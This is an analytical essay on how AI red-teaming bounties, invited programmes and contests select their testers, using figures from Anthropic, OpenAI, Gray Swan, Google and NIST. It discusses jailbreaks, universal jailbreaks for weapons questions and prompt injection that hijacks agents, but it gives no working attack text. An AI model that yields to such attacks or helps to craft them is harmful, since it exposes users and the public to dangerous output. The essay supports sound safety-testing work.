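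Staff then check the report, a step called triage. Anthropic wants detailed instructions for reproducing the flaw and a working proof of concept. It also tells testers to add their HackerOne username to a header in their web requests. This is easy for a professional, but Lindiwe would have to look up what a header is. Many people fail at this stage. Wang and colleagues found that most reports to Google didn't lead to a product bug, a fault that Google passes to the team responsible for the product.

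The developer pays testers only for finding a bug. In BusinessThink's *When computer hackers turn out to be the good guys*, a full-time bounty hunter called Shah recalls earning $1,500 from PayPal for eight hours' work. He adds that testers can also spend many hours finding nothing and can't predict their income.

This uncertainty matters even when two people are equally skilled. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance per month of finding a flaw worth $5,000. They both earn $500 a month on average, but each has a 53 percent chance (0.9^6) of earning nothing in the first six months. A tester with a salary or family support can wait, but one who has to pay rent may prefer a job that pays less on average but pays every week. Sridhar and Ng report that the vast majority of bounty hunters work part-time and that 27 percent are full-time students. Those findings are consistent with this explanation,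 although students may also join for the practice.

Bounties do remove some barriers. People used to make money from security research mainly through consulting and similar work, which often required business skills, a particular education or living in the right place, according to Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*. Bounty hunters don't need these. In 2023 Google's bounties paid 632 people in 68 countries. But a very international pool can still consist almost entirely of people who know how to attack software.

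### OpenAI's two public bounties

OpenAI's security bounty pays much more than it did in 2023, when the maximum was $20,000. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced a new maximum of $100,000. The company also raised its ordinary rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. The safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

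| | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Vulnerabilities in products and infrastructure | Hijacked or harmful AI agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls |
| Highest reward | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 |
| Average reward in spring 2026 | $590.95 over three months | $500 for the first two reports |
| Evidence | Bonus for high-quality reports | Prompt injection must work at least half the time |
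| Returning testers | Five loyalty tiers with rising bonuses | No comparable scheme announced at launch |

Someone who can find both kinds of fault has a reason to look for security flaws, because the top reward is at least 13 times as large. The average rewards were much closer, at least before the November increase, so the difference for an ordinary tester is smaller than the top rewards suggest. Top rewards have always been a poor guide to typical earnings. Fortune (2023) reported that most rewards in the first days of the 2023 bounty were between $200 and $300, although the advertised maximum was $20,000.

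The loyalty tiers presumably favour people who have reported flaws before, so a newcomer who reports the same flaw equally well would earn less. This gives experienced testers a reason to stay but makes it harder for the bounty to attract new ones.

The safety bounty's rule on prompt injection gives OpenAI a clear standard for attacks whose results vary between attempts, but it excludes some dangerous ones. An attack that works 30 percent of the time fails the test, yet an attacker who tried it independently on ten people would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). Borderline attacks also need repeated testing, because one that really works 60 percent of the time has a one in six chance of succeeding fewer than five times when staff try it ten times. Testers with the resources to run an attack hundreds of times can find out beforehand whether it is reliable enough.

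OpenAI's public bounty still excludes jailbreaks, and the original reason for excluding them still affects who can take part. In 2023 OpenAI told testers to report model safety problems through a separate form. It said these problems needed substantial research and were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

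This is partly true. Fixing a faulty password check protects everyone, but if OpenAI blocked Lindiwe's exact prompt, a slightly different one might still work. Staff would then have to decide whether each new wording was a separate fault or a duplicate, and the company could pay for the same weakness many times.

Companies that run conventional security bounties face a similar problem but have found ways to deal with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before running certain commands, and testers keep finding ways around this. Anthropic says in its bounty policy that it is working on a broader fix and will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. A developer could treat jailbreaks the same way by paying for the first example of a general weakness but not for its variants.

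OpenAI's later programmes also weaken its 2023 argument. Prompt injection, like a jailbreak, depends on how a model responds to text, and OpenAI now pays for reports of it. OpenAI also pays for jailbreaks in private campaigns, which use a fixed set of questions to define success. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar search for universal jailbreaks. The argument therefore shows that a jailbreak bounty needs a narrow definition of success, but not that one is impossible.

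The safety bounty still reflects this idea, because it requires a discrete fix for faults outside its listed categories. Lindiwe can explain exactly why a drug combination is dangerous, but not what OpenAI should change in the model or its filters. The condition therefore favours people who understand how the system works over people who understand the harm.

### Who responds to a higher reward

Rewards were one of the most important motives for bounty hunters in a 2023 survey by Akgul and colleagues, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. But higher rewards seem to produce only slightly more valid reports.

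Economists measure this response with price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Sridhar and Ng studied HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which include more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so a 10 percent increase in rewards would bring 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its rewards would add less than one a month. Sridhar and Ng conclude that bounty hunters largely have motives other than money, such as experience, reputation and altruism.

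That conclusion goes further than the estimate. Someone who takes part mainly for the money can still find no more flaws when the reward doubles, because the remaining flaws are difficult or they have no more time. Sridhar and Ng also lacked data on the severity of the flaws, which they think probably made their estimate too low. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners hardly respond to price because they want exposure, while the best testers have more options and respond more.

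An increase in Google's bug bounties supports the managers' view. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, a team at Google Research, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Across all tiers, testers found about 13 more bugs a month, and the elasticity was 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. But Tier 0 bugs rose 900 percent, from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, while the average payment for them rose 124 percent. Dividing the percentage rise in bugs by the percentage rise in payment gives an elasticity of about 7.

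The Tier 0 estimate is based on very few bugs. The monthly averages imply six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the elasticity is 2.2 to 32.4. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may also have attracted attention. The response was probably much stronger for Tier 0 than for other bugs, but its size is very uncertain.

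Both selection and effort seem to have contributed. People who had reported to Google before found more Tier 0 bugs than they used to, which suggests they moved their effort to better-paid targets. The number of newcomers per month didn't rise significantly, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and newcomers found a larger share of all bugs than in earlier six-month periods. The higher rewards therefore probably attracted a few highly skilled specialists.

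This was a good result for Google, which wanted serious security flaws. An AI developer that needs rare technical skills could reasonably do the same. But the comparison between old and new participants doesn't show whether the newcomers knew about different subjects, so it gives no reason to expect that a larger jailbreak prize would attract experts in other fields, such as pharmacists.

A few people also do much of the work. According to a figure cited by Sridhar and Ng, 7 percent of hackers on HackerOne make nearly 40 percent of all valid submissions. That means the average member of this group makes almost nine times as many valid reports as the average hacker outside it. Earnings are probably even more concentrated if the same people also find the more severe, better-paid flaws. A count of everyone who signed up would not show this imbalance.

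These findings all predate the surge in AI-written reports. Sridhar and Ng's data end in January 2020, and Wang and colleagues' main data end in December 2024. Wang and colleagues also used Google's bounty for open-source software as a comparison because its rewards had stayed about the same. By October 2026, Google had stopped accepting many of the reports this bounty used to receive.

### What cheap reports did to the entry rules

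Google temporarily closed its open-source bounty to reports about product vulnerabilities after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had warned in March about reports of low-impact problems and of bugs that an AI had made up. Google had also spent much of the year praising AI for finding real bugs faster. Other technology companies complain of similar surges, as Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. GitHub notes that some bounties have shut down entirely. The bounty for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, has also closed.

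The effort of writing a report used to discourage people from sending in guesses. Suppose an unchecked report has a one in a hundred chance of earning $500, which makes it worth $5 on average. Few people would spend a day writing a report for that, but someone with an AI tool might spend two minutes. If staff need half an hour to check each report, they spend 50 hours on a hundred reports to find, on average, one real flaw. Paying only for valid reports doesn't stop people from sending guesses, because a rejected report wastes only two minutes of the sender's time.

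GitHub first responded by asking for a working proof of concept and telling testers to check the output of any tool before submitting it. It didn't ban AI, and says the best outside researchers use it. Lindiwe could ask a chatbot to help her write a proof of concept, and GitHub wouldn't object as long as the proof worked. But careless reports from other newcomers have made companies less willing to give people like her a chance.

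In July 2026 GitHub divided its bug bounty into a public programme and a permanent invited tier. Invited testers get faster replies and work more closely with GitHub's engineers.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the invited tier, a tester must have found at least one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity flaws. A newcomer who qualifies with four medium flaws earns $8,000 for them, while an established member would earn $30,000 for the same work. Newcomers effectively give up $22,000 to join, which is easiest for people with another income. HackerOne's chief executive told Sridhar and Ng that building a strong reputation takes at least two or three years, so membership of such tiers may change slowly.

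The public programme also limits how many reports newcomers can submit. HackerOne gives each tester a "signal" score based on how their earlier reports turned out, and people below GitHub's threshold get up to four initial submissions to establish a record. In a hypothetical case, a newcomer whose reports each have a 20 percent chance of being valid has a 41 percent chance of failing all four times (0.8^4). For a practised tester with a 60 percent chance each time, the figure is less than 3 percent. The limit can therefore be a serious obstacle for inexperienced testers while barely affecting practised ones.

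GitHub has good reasons to accept that drawback. Even before AI-written reports became common, public bounties on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports, according to figures Sridhar and Ng cite. At Google, the vast majority of newcomers never found a product bug. A limit on newcomers should therefore mostly remove invalid reports and give staff more time for valid ones.

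The Google study also shows that a stricter limit could keep out people who find flaws, because some of the new finds after the pay rise came from people with no earlier record there. Newcomers that productive would probably get past GitHub's limit easily. The people most likely to drop out are those who know something unusual but write poor first reports. GitHub may lose little without them, because it is looking for conventional security flaws. An AI developer that used the same rules in a safety bounty could lose the doctors, teachers and speakers of less common languages whose knowledge its own staff lack.

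Whether GitHub's new rules are worthwhile depends on how they affect the number of valid flaws reported, including those that newcomers find. The share of reports that are valid is not enough to judge by. If valid reports fell from 100 to 80 while invalid ones fell from 900 to 120, the valid share would rise from 10 to 40 percent. Staff would have far fewer reports to read, but they would learn of 20 fewer flaws.

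### Bounties for biased outputs

Some organisations have tried to extend bounties to bias, where a system treats groups of people unfairly. This could attract people who have experienced such bias, including many with no background in security. Twitter held a "Bias Bounty" in 2021, and the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran another with Bugcrowd. AI Village, which organises AI security events at DEF CON, described both as competitions. It then planned its own event, which it called the first to pay true bounties for findings of bias.

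Competition organisers can stop once they have awarded the prizes, and they don't have to explain to each loser why their entry failed. But in a bounty, every tester who submits a valid report can claim payment. If a company on Bugcrowd unfairly refuses to pay, the platform can pay the tester from a special fund, and it may remove companies that do this too often. A company that runs its own bounty faces another risk, because a tester whose report it rejects can publish the finding immediately.

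A competition therefore limits the organiser's costs, but someone with a real but modest finding can lose to a more impressive entry and earn nothing. This format probably favours people who can prepare a polished submission before a deadline. A standing bounty would suit someone who comes across a problem in everyday use. Organisers can't tell from the prizes alone whether either format attracts different people from an ordinary security bounty. They would have to compare entrants' backgrounds and count how many had never reported a security flaw.

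Proving bias is also harder than proving most security flaws. AI Village notes that Google and Microsoft left bias out of their AI bounties and considers this understandable because a sound test needs a carefully built set of questions and a reliable way to score the answers. Small mistakes in either can lead a developer to train its model towards the wrong goal.

Lindiwe could demonstrate her jailbreak with a single conversation. Suppose she also suspected that the chatbot gives wrong advice about medicines more often in Zulu than in English. One bad answer in Zulu would prove very little. If the true error rates were 15 percent in Zulu and 5 percent in English, she would need to ask about 140 questions in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. She would then have to judge all 280 answers without knowing whether anyone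 would pay her. A bias bounty that demands this much proof may mostly attract people with statistical training and spare time, unless the developer runs the large-scale tests itself after someone like Lindiwe reports a suspicion.

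## Invited testers and public contests: how access, reputation and mission select participants

A developer can select its own testers instead of accepting whoever answers a public offer. This lets it look for particular skills and backgrounds, but only among the people who apply, and an invited tester can still decide the work isn't worth the effort.

### From 800 applicants to 183 active testers

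Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people drop out of such a programme. To test its "constitutional classifiers", filters that block dangerous questions and answers, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, reports that 800 people applied, and that Anthropic invited 405 and counted 183 of those as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and set off the filters at least three times.

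Anthropic turned away about half of the 800 applicants, and 55 percent of the 405 people it invited did little or nothing. The other 183 were active testers, equal to 23 percent of the applicants. (Six of the 405 came by other routes, which hardly changes these shares.) Anthropic received 113 reports, so at least 70 of the active testers never sent one.

Anthropic screened people with a written application, which covered their experience with jailbreaks and included some open questions. Its model Claude 3 Opus graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. Most of them had jailbroken models before and some were full-time bug hunters, though there were also professors and newcomers. Lindiwe, the hospital pharmacist, might score well for ethics but badly for skill, because she would describe her jailbreak as something odd she had noticed at work.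 The paper reports scores only for people who got in, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of people the screening removed.

Grading people on ethics also makes the pool less like the people the filters have to stop. Anthropic had an obvious reason to do it, since it was about to give strangers practice and feedback on extracting weapons information. A well-meaning tester can stand in for a malicious one only if they are equally skilled and try equally hard. The active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, or about 26 hours each. Someone who wanted to build a weapon might spend much longer.

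Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour. The estimate of hours worked is rough, so the hourly rate could plausibly be anywhere from $13 to $29. Even $29 an hour is poor pay for a skilled security tester, and nobody could count on being paid, so many participants presumably had other reasons to take part.

In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version of the filters online for a week and let anyone attack it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, succeeded in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

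| | Invited bounty | Open demo |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application and screening | Open to anyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (26 each) | 3,700 (11 each) |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

These results don't show that open entry works better than screening. The invited bounty used stricter filters, which would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and the demo's automatic grader gave attackers much quicker feedback. The post also doesn't describe the backgrounds of the 339 participants. That number may be too low, because a chart in the post gives it as the number of people who got past the first question.

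Anthropic launched the demo without a prize, then two days later offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The post gives only the total number of participants. Daily counts of new ones would have provided some rare evidence of how many people the money attracted, although news of the demo was also spreading that week.

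### OpenAI's network of experts

OpenAI has tried to attract people who would be unlikely to enter a jailbreaking bounty. OpenAI (2023) invited experts in fields including chemistry, child safety, healthcare, law and linguistics to apply to its Red Teaming Network. Applicants didn't need technical ability or AI experience. OpenAI prioritized geographic variety and looked for people who spoke more than one language or came from underrepresented groups.

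The terms would suit Lindiwe much better than a bounty. OpenAI promised to pay members for the time they spent on a project, whether or not they found anything, and said that even five hours a year would be useful. But it didn't state an hourly rate, so an applicant couldn't tell whether the work would pay better than an extra hospital shift.

The selection criteria also included being "passionate about improving AI safety" and having no conflicts of interest. People already in the AI safety community can easily demonstrate that passion. A pharmacist who thinks the chatbot is bad at pharmacy work may not feel that the description fits her, even though OpenAI said it wanted knowledge like hers.

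Joining the network doesn't guarantee any work, because OpenAI chooses members for each project. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the company's staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misinformation and bias. Outside experts can suggest further areas, but only once they are on the project. A pharmacist in the network might therefore never be chosen if nobody on the staff suspected a problem with advice about medicines.

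### Why contests attract confident people with free time

Contests usually don't screen entrants, so who takes part depends mostly on who is attracted by the prizes. Good work can still lose to better entries, so anyone thinking of entering has to guess how good the competition will be. People who think highly of their own abilities are therefore more likely to enter.

Suppose two equally good testers each have a 5 percent chance of winning $20,000 for 60 hours' work, which makes the contest worth about $17 an hour to each. If one believes the chance is 10 percent and the other believes it is 2 percent, they will expect about $33 and $7 an hour respectively. The first would probably enter and the second would not, despite their equal skill. This is an inference from how prizes work, as the contests described here have published no data on their entrants' confidence.

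Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests of this kind on a platform called the Arena. Its largest contest of 2025 lasted a month and challenged people to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

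According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of the $171,800 in prizes went to leaderboards for the people with the most successful attacks, or "breaks". Faster contestants won ties, and new tasks appeared on Saturdays at 1 pm US Eastern time, which is evening in Durban. A student with a free weekend could start immediately, but Lindiwe might be on a hospital shift.

Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people, about 8 percent of participants, won money. The top ten received $53,712, or 31 percent of the total, and made at least 14 percent of all breaks. The top five each finished with 924 breaks, so only speed determined their order. Competing with people this skilled takes a great deal of time.

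Some of the rules favoured newcomers. Gray Swan set aside $100 for each of the first 50 new users to break a model, although this was only 3 percent of the prize money. It also divided $45,000 among all breaks, which in its own example would make each break worth $5. But it paid nobody less than $100 and carried smaller amounts over to later contests, so someone who found one serious fault and missed the newcomers' prize would have to keep playing to be paid.

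The leaderboards also led to jobs. Gray Swan promised the ten people with the most breaks fast-tracked interviews with the company and the UK institute. In June, Gray Swan (2025) announced that it had hired more than ten Arena participants as contractors. These job prospects would not attract people who are happy in another profession, such as pharmacy.

### A smaller pool for harder tasks

Success on the Arena used to require less technical skill. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that its top performer was once a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. An employer would probably not have picked a lawyer for that work from a pile of applications, but open entry let the lawyer demonstrate the skill directly.

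Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to test the leading models has since shrunk. Models have become harder to break, and attacking an agent now often involves setting up web pages or files for it to come across, which takes more technical expertise than arguing with a chatbot. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become competent without years of experience.

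This judgment comes from someone who knows the contestants well, but Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject and the published numbers can't confirm the trend. Gray Swan says the first Arena contest, in autumn 2024, had 631 participants. The one in spring 2025 had almost 2,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a later contest had 464, but that contest covered a narrower type of attack and its main part lasted only two weeks.

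The size of the Arena's community is an even less reliable guide. Kahn puts it at about 15,000, based on membership of a chat server, where someone can stay for years without testing anything. Gray Swan's marketing page *Test Safety at Scale* gives more than 23,000. Fredrikson said the community had not shrunk but would have without a lot of work to keep people interested.

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest on prompt injection, its largest so far. It also added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for the best performers to join paid testing projects. The big prizes will probably attract specialists, because they are for the kind of task that Fredrikson says has become too technical for many people. The beginners' challenges could attract other people who want a certificate.

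Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that lack safeguards. If it recruits these testers mainly from the top of the public leaderboards, any skew in the public contests will carry over to the private arenas.

Some testers stay for reasons other than money. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge. Bettridge began because it was funny to watch the models fail, and later came to think the testing was important. A higher prize might make little difference to someone like this, and it wouldn't motivate people who don't find the challenges fun.

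### A $500,000 challenge and a hacker convention

OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge of August 2025 concentrated its rewards even more. The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. Entrants had 21 days, and ten teams of up to five people would receive $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). Holistic AI, a company that was among the winners, says more than 600 teams took part, so fewer than 2 percent could win any money.

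MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a machine-learning research centre in Munich, mentions over 5,900 participants. If the 600 teams in the final ranking had five members each, they would include only 3,000 people, so roughly half of the participants, and possibly many more, seem never to have reached it. The larger number probably includes people who only signed up.

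Many of those who finished had something to gain besides the prize. Holistic AI sells AI governance software and used its win to promote that software. MCML celebrated a junior researcher whose team placed in the top 20, a result that helps an academic career even without prize money. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices* that the challenge asked for "novel" vulnerabilities. To judge whether a flaw is novel, contestants need to know which flaws others have already found, which is much easier for researchers who follow the field.

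The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 required far less of participants. They had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* puts the turnout at 2,244 people, who sent an average of about 74 messages each. The time commitment was small, but only people at the convention in Las Vegas could take part.

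SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 US states, about a tenth of the participants. Offering a more expensive graphics card as a prize is unlikely to have had the same effect, because the students' main obstacle was presumably the cost of travel.

### What two experiments with health workers add

Developers don't appear to have tested how the wording of an offer changes who applies to test their models. Economists have done so for community health workers in Africa, and two of their experiments seem to have opposite results.

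In 2010 Zambia's government was hiring health assistants to visit households in remote areas. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied the recruitment posters between districts (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). One poster advertised a chance to "boost your career" and presented medical experts as future colleagues. The other read, "Want to serve your community?" Everyone hired then received the same information about career prospects and trained together for a year, after which the two groups had similar views of those prospects. Differences in their later work should therefore be due to selection.

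The career poster attracted applicants who were more talented on average but cared less about helping others. But among the most talented applicants, both groups cared equally about helping others, and the selection panels hired mostly from these top applicants. Recruits who answered the career poster visited 29 percent more households and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 percent compared with the other areas.

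Ashraf and colleagues explain this by the other jobs open to talented people. In a simplified version, each person has a caring score from 0 to 10 for how much they care about the work, and their other options are worth as many points as their talent score. If the job offers only the chance to help, people apply when their caring score is at least as high as their talent score. Someone with a talent of 6 needs a caring score of 6, and the most talented applicant has 10 for both. If the job also offers career prospects worth 4 points, someone with a talent of 6 needs a caring score of only 2, so people who care less also apply at that level of talent. But the most talented applicant now has a talent of 14 and still has a caring score of 10.

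In Uganda, advertising higher pay had worse results. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how the charity BRAC recruited part-time health promoters, who visit households and also sell health products. The recruitment leaflets, described in J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, were all for the same job, but depending on their group, women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), up to 30,000 shillings, or at least 7,000 shillings (about $2).

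The highest pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in healthcare were less likely to apply when they saw it. The women it recruited performed fewer checks on mothers before and after birth, and after two years they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Deserranno attributes these results to high pay making the job look less useful to the community. Some may also have quit because they earned much less than the leaflet had led them to hope.

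The two results are compatible. Zambia's poster advertised a career, while BRAC's leaflet advertised high pay for work that many people saw as a form of service. Zambia's panels could also choose applicants who were both talented and caring, whereas a BRAC officer with two or three candidates for each vacancy could not be very selective. Ashraf and colleagues note that hiring at random from the Zambian applicants might have brought in more talent but less social motivation.

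For AI developers, the Zambian result is most relevant to programmes with many applicants and a careful selection process. Anthropic's bounty had two applicants for every place, and the Arena's promise of job interviews resembles the career poster. But a selection panel that scores people on past jailbreaks will mostly find experienced jailbreakers. Social motivation may matter less in red-teaming than in healthcare, because someone who only wants the money can still find a real fault.

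The more important part of the Ugandan result is that the people put off were those with experience of health volunteering. If a $50,000 prize makes a test of medical advice look like a game for hackers, it could discourage a pharmacist who already reports medication errors without payment. No AI programme has shown this, and health workers who serve their neighbours for years are very different from people who attack a chatbot for a week. The effects vary even among public-service jobs. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* that changing the recruitment offer made little difference in Sierra Leone, whereas financial incentives and community monitoring did matter.

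### Secrecy, legal risk and distress

OpenAI let members of its network publish their own research, but warned that work on its projects could remain confidential "for an indefinite period". That condition could put off academics and people like Lindiwe. OpenAI has often published red-teaming findings itself, so the public may still hear of a problem, but the company decides when and in how much detail.

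Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse a model, and recommend strictly controlling access and information. In the 2025 Arena contest, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a tester who published a jailbreak after one company had fixed it could still expose another company's customers.

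That argument justifies keeping some findings secret for a long time, but not applying the same terms to every finding. In 2025, Gray Swan asked contestants to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the event. Most academics could accept a month's delay. A developer could set a similar limit for findings about a chatbot's bad advice on medicines, where publication might protect patients, and keep findings about weapons secret indefinitely.

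Documented cases of people who turned down AI red-teaming because of its terms are hard to find. Someone who declines a confidential project has little reason to announce it, and developers rarely publish refusals. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's first classifier bounty, in which 222 of the people invited never became active. Some may have objected to the terms, but others may have been busy or lost interest, and the published numbers don't separate them. The survey of HackerOne's leading testers provides better evidence, from conventional security, that legal fear keeps people silent.

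Joining an official programme removes much of the legal risk. Arena contestants attack simulated systems with the organisers' permission, and people who test an open-weight model on their own computers don't need access to anyone else's. The risk is greater for outsiders, including the hundreds whom Anthropic turned away. In its post on the open demo, Anthropic says that in ordinary use it could monitor its traffic for people who repeatedly trigger the filters and investigate them. This is a sensible defence against someone trying to make a weapon, but a curious chemist without an invitation would look much the same and might avoid the subject.

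Distress probably affects contests and invited programmes differently. Bettridge found it funny when a model failed, and a contest that people enter for fun will tend to attract those who can treat harmful material as part of a game. A victim of a scam or a stalker may not want to enter. An invited programme can at least ask such a person directly and offer support. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, which means telling people what they will see before they agree, though some will still decline once they know.

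## Which failures a skewed group of testers finds and misses

Bounties, contests and invited programmes each favour some people over others, but this changes what a red team finds only if different people find different failures. A simple model shows how much difference it could make. Suppose each attempt by a tester in group g has a probability q_gk of finding failure k, and the group makes n_g attempts. The chance that someone finds the failure is:

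P(k is found) = 1 − Π(1 − q_gk)^n_g

A single attempt misses the failure with probability 1 − q_gk. Raising this to the power n_g gives the chance that the whole group misses it, and Π multiplies the results for all the groups. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one attempt finds the failure.

### Why more of the same testers add little

In a made-up example, a chatbot has one technical fault and one fault that appears only in Zulu. On each attempt, a security specialist has a 2 percent chance of finding the technical fault and a 0.01 percent chance of finding the Zulu fault. A Zulu speaker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the technical fault and a 2 percent chance of finding the Zulu fault.

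| Attempts by specialists | Attempts by Zulu speakers | Chance of finding the technical fault | Chance of finding the Zulu fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| 400 | 0 | Nearly 100% | 4% |
| 190 | 10 | 98% | 20% |
| 150 | 50 | 95% | 64% |
| 100 | 100 | 88% | 87% |

Doubling the specialists' attempts adds only two percentage points to the chance of finding the Zulu fault. Giving ten of the original 200 attempts to Zulu speakers adds 18 points and hardly changes the chance of finding the technical fault. Specialists working alone would need more than 20,000 attempts to have an 87 percent chance of finding the Zulu fault.

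The best split depends on how many of the faults are technical. If the chatbot had nine such technical faults for every Zulu one, 200 attempts by specialists would find about 89 percent of all the faults on average, and an even split would find 88 percent. The mix of 150 and 50 would find 92 percent. A developer rarely knows these proportions in advance, but the example suggests a few unusual testers can be worth having even when most faults are technical.

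The model also holds only if attempts are independent, but one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Suppose only one in ten Zulu speakers knows enough about medicines to find the Zulu fault, and each of their attempts has a 20 percent chance of finding it. The average chance per attempt is still 2 percent. But if ten Zulu speakers make ten attempts each, the chance that any of them finds the fault is about 61 percent, because all ten may lack the right knowledge. A hundred Zulu speakers making one attempt each would bring it back to 87 percent. The number of different people therefore matters as well as the number of attempts, which puts contests and bounties at a disadvantage when a few people do much of the work.

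In this example, Zulu speakers are 200 times as likely as specialists to find the Zulu fault on a given attempt. To find out whether real groups differ by nearly this much, an organiser would have to record who made each attempt and whether it succeeded.

### Two exercises that recruited beyond security experts

In autumn 2024 the US standards agency NIST ran a pilot called ARIA to test AI applications. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the red-teaming part and let any adult living in the United States enrol. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security professionals.

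Participants tried to make applications reveal television spoilers, ignore dietary restrictions or invent facts about travel. According to NIST's instructions (2025), these tasks stood in for more serious failures, with spoilers, for example, representing private or dangerous information. Someone without technical training could understand such a task immediately, but a pharmacist's knowledge of medicines would have been little help.

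Humane Intelligence then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a cybersecurity conference. Kennedy and colleagues say that this team had a broad range of backgrounds, but their paper doesn't break down the participants or their results by group. The aim of the first exercise was to produce as many failures as possible, so someone who found a single rare failure would have struggled to reach the top 7 percent. Open enrolment may therefore have added less variety to the second team than to the first.

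The pilot also used scripted prompts and ordinary users, so both can be compared with the red-teamers. In NIST's account of the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST published example scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
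| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing scores across applications, but within the rows, each type of testing produced the highest score once. The meal planner did worst on a script of eight simple messages about hamburgers and hot dogs, including requests for someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. It would have appeared much safer if red-teamers alone had tested it.

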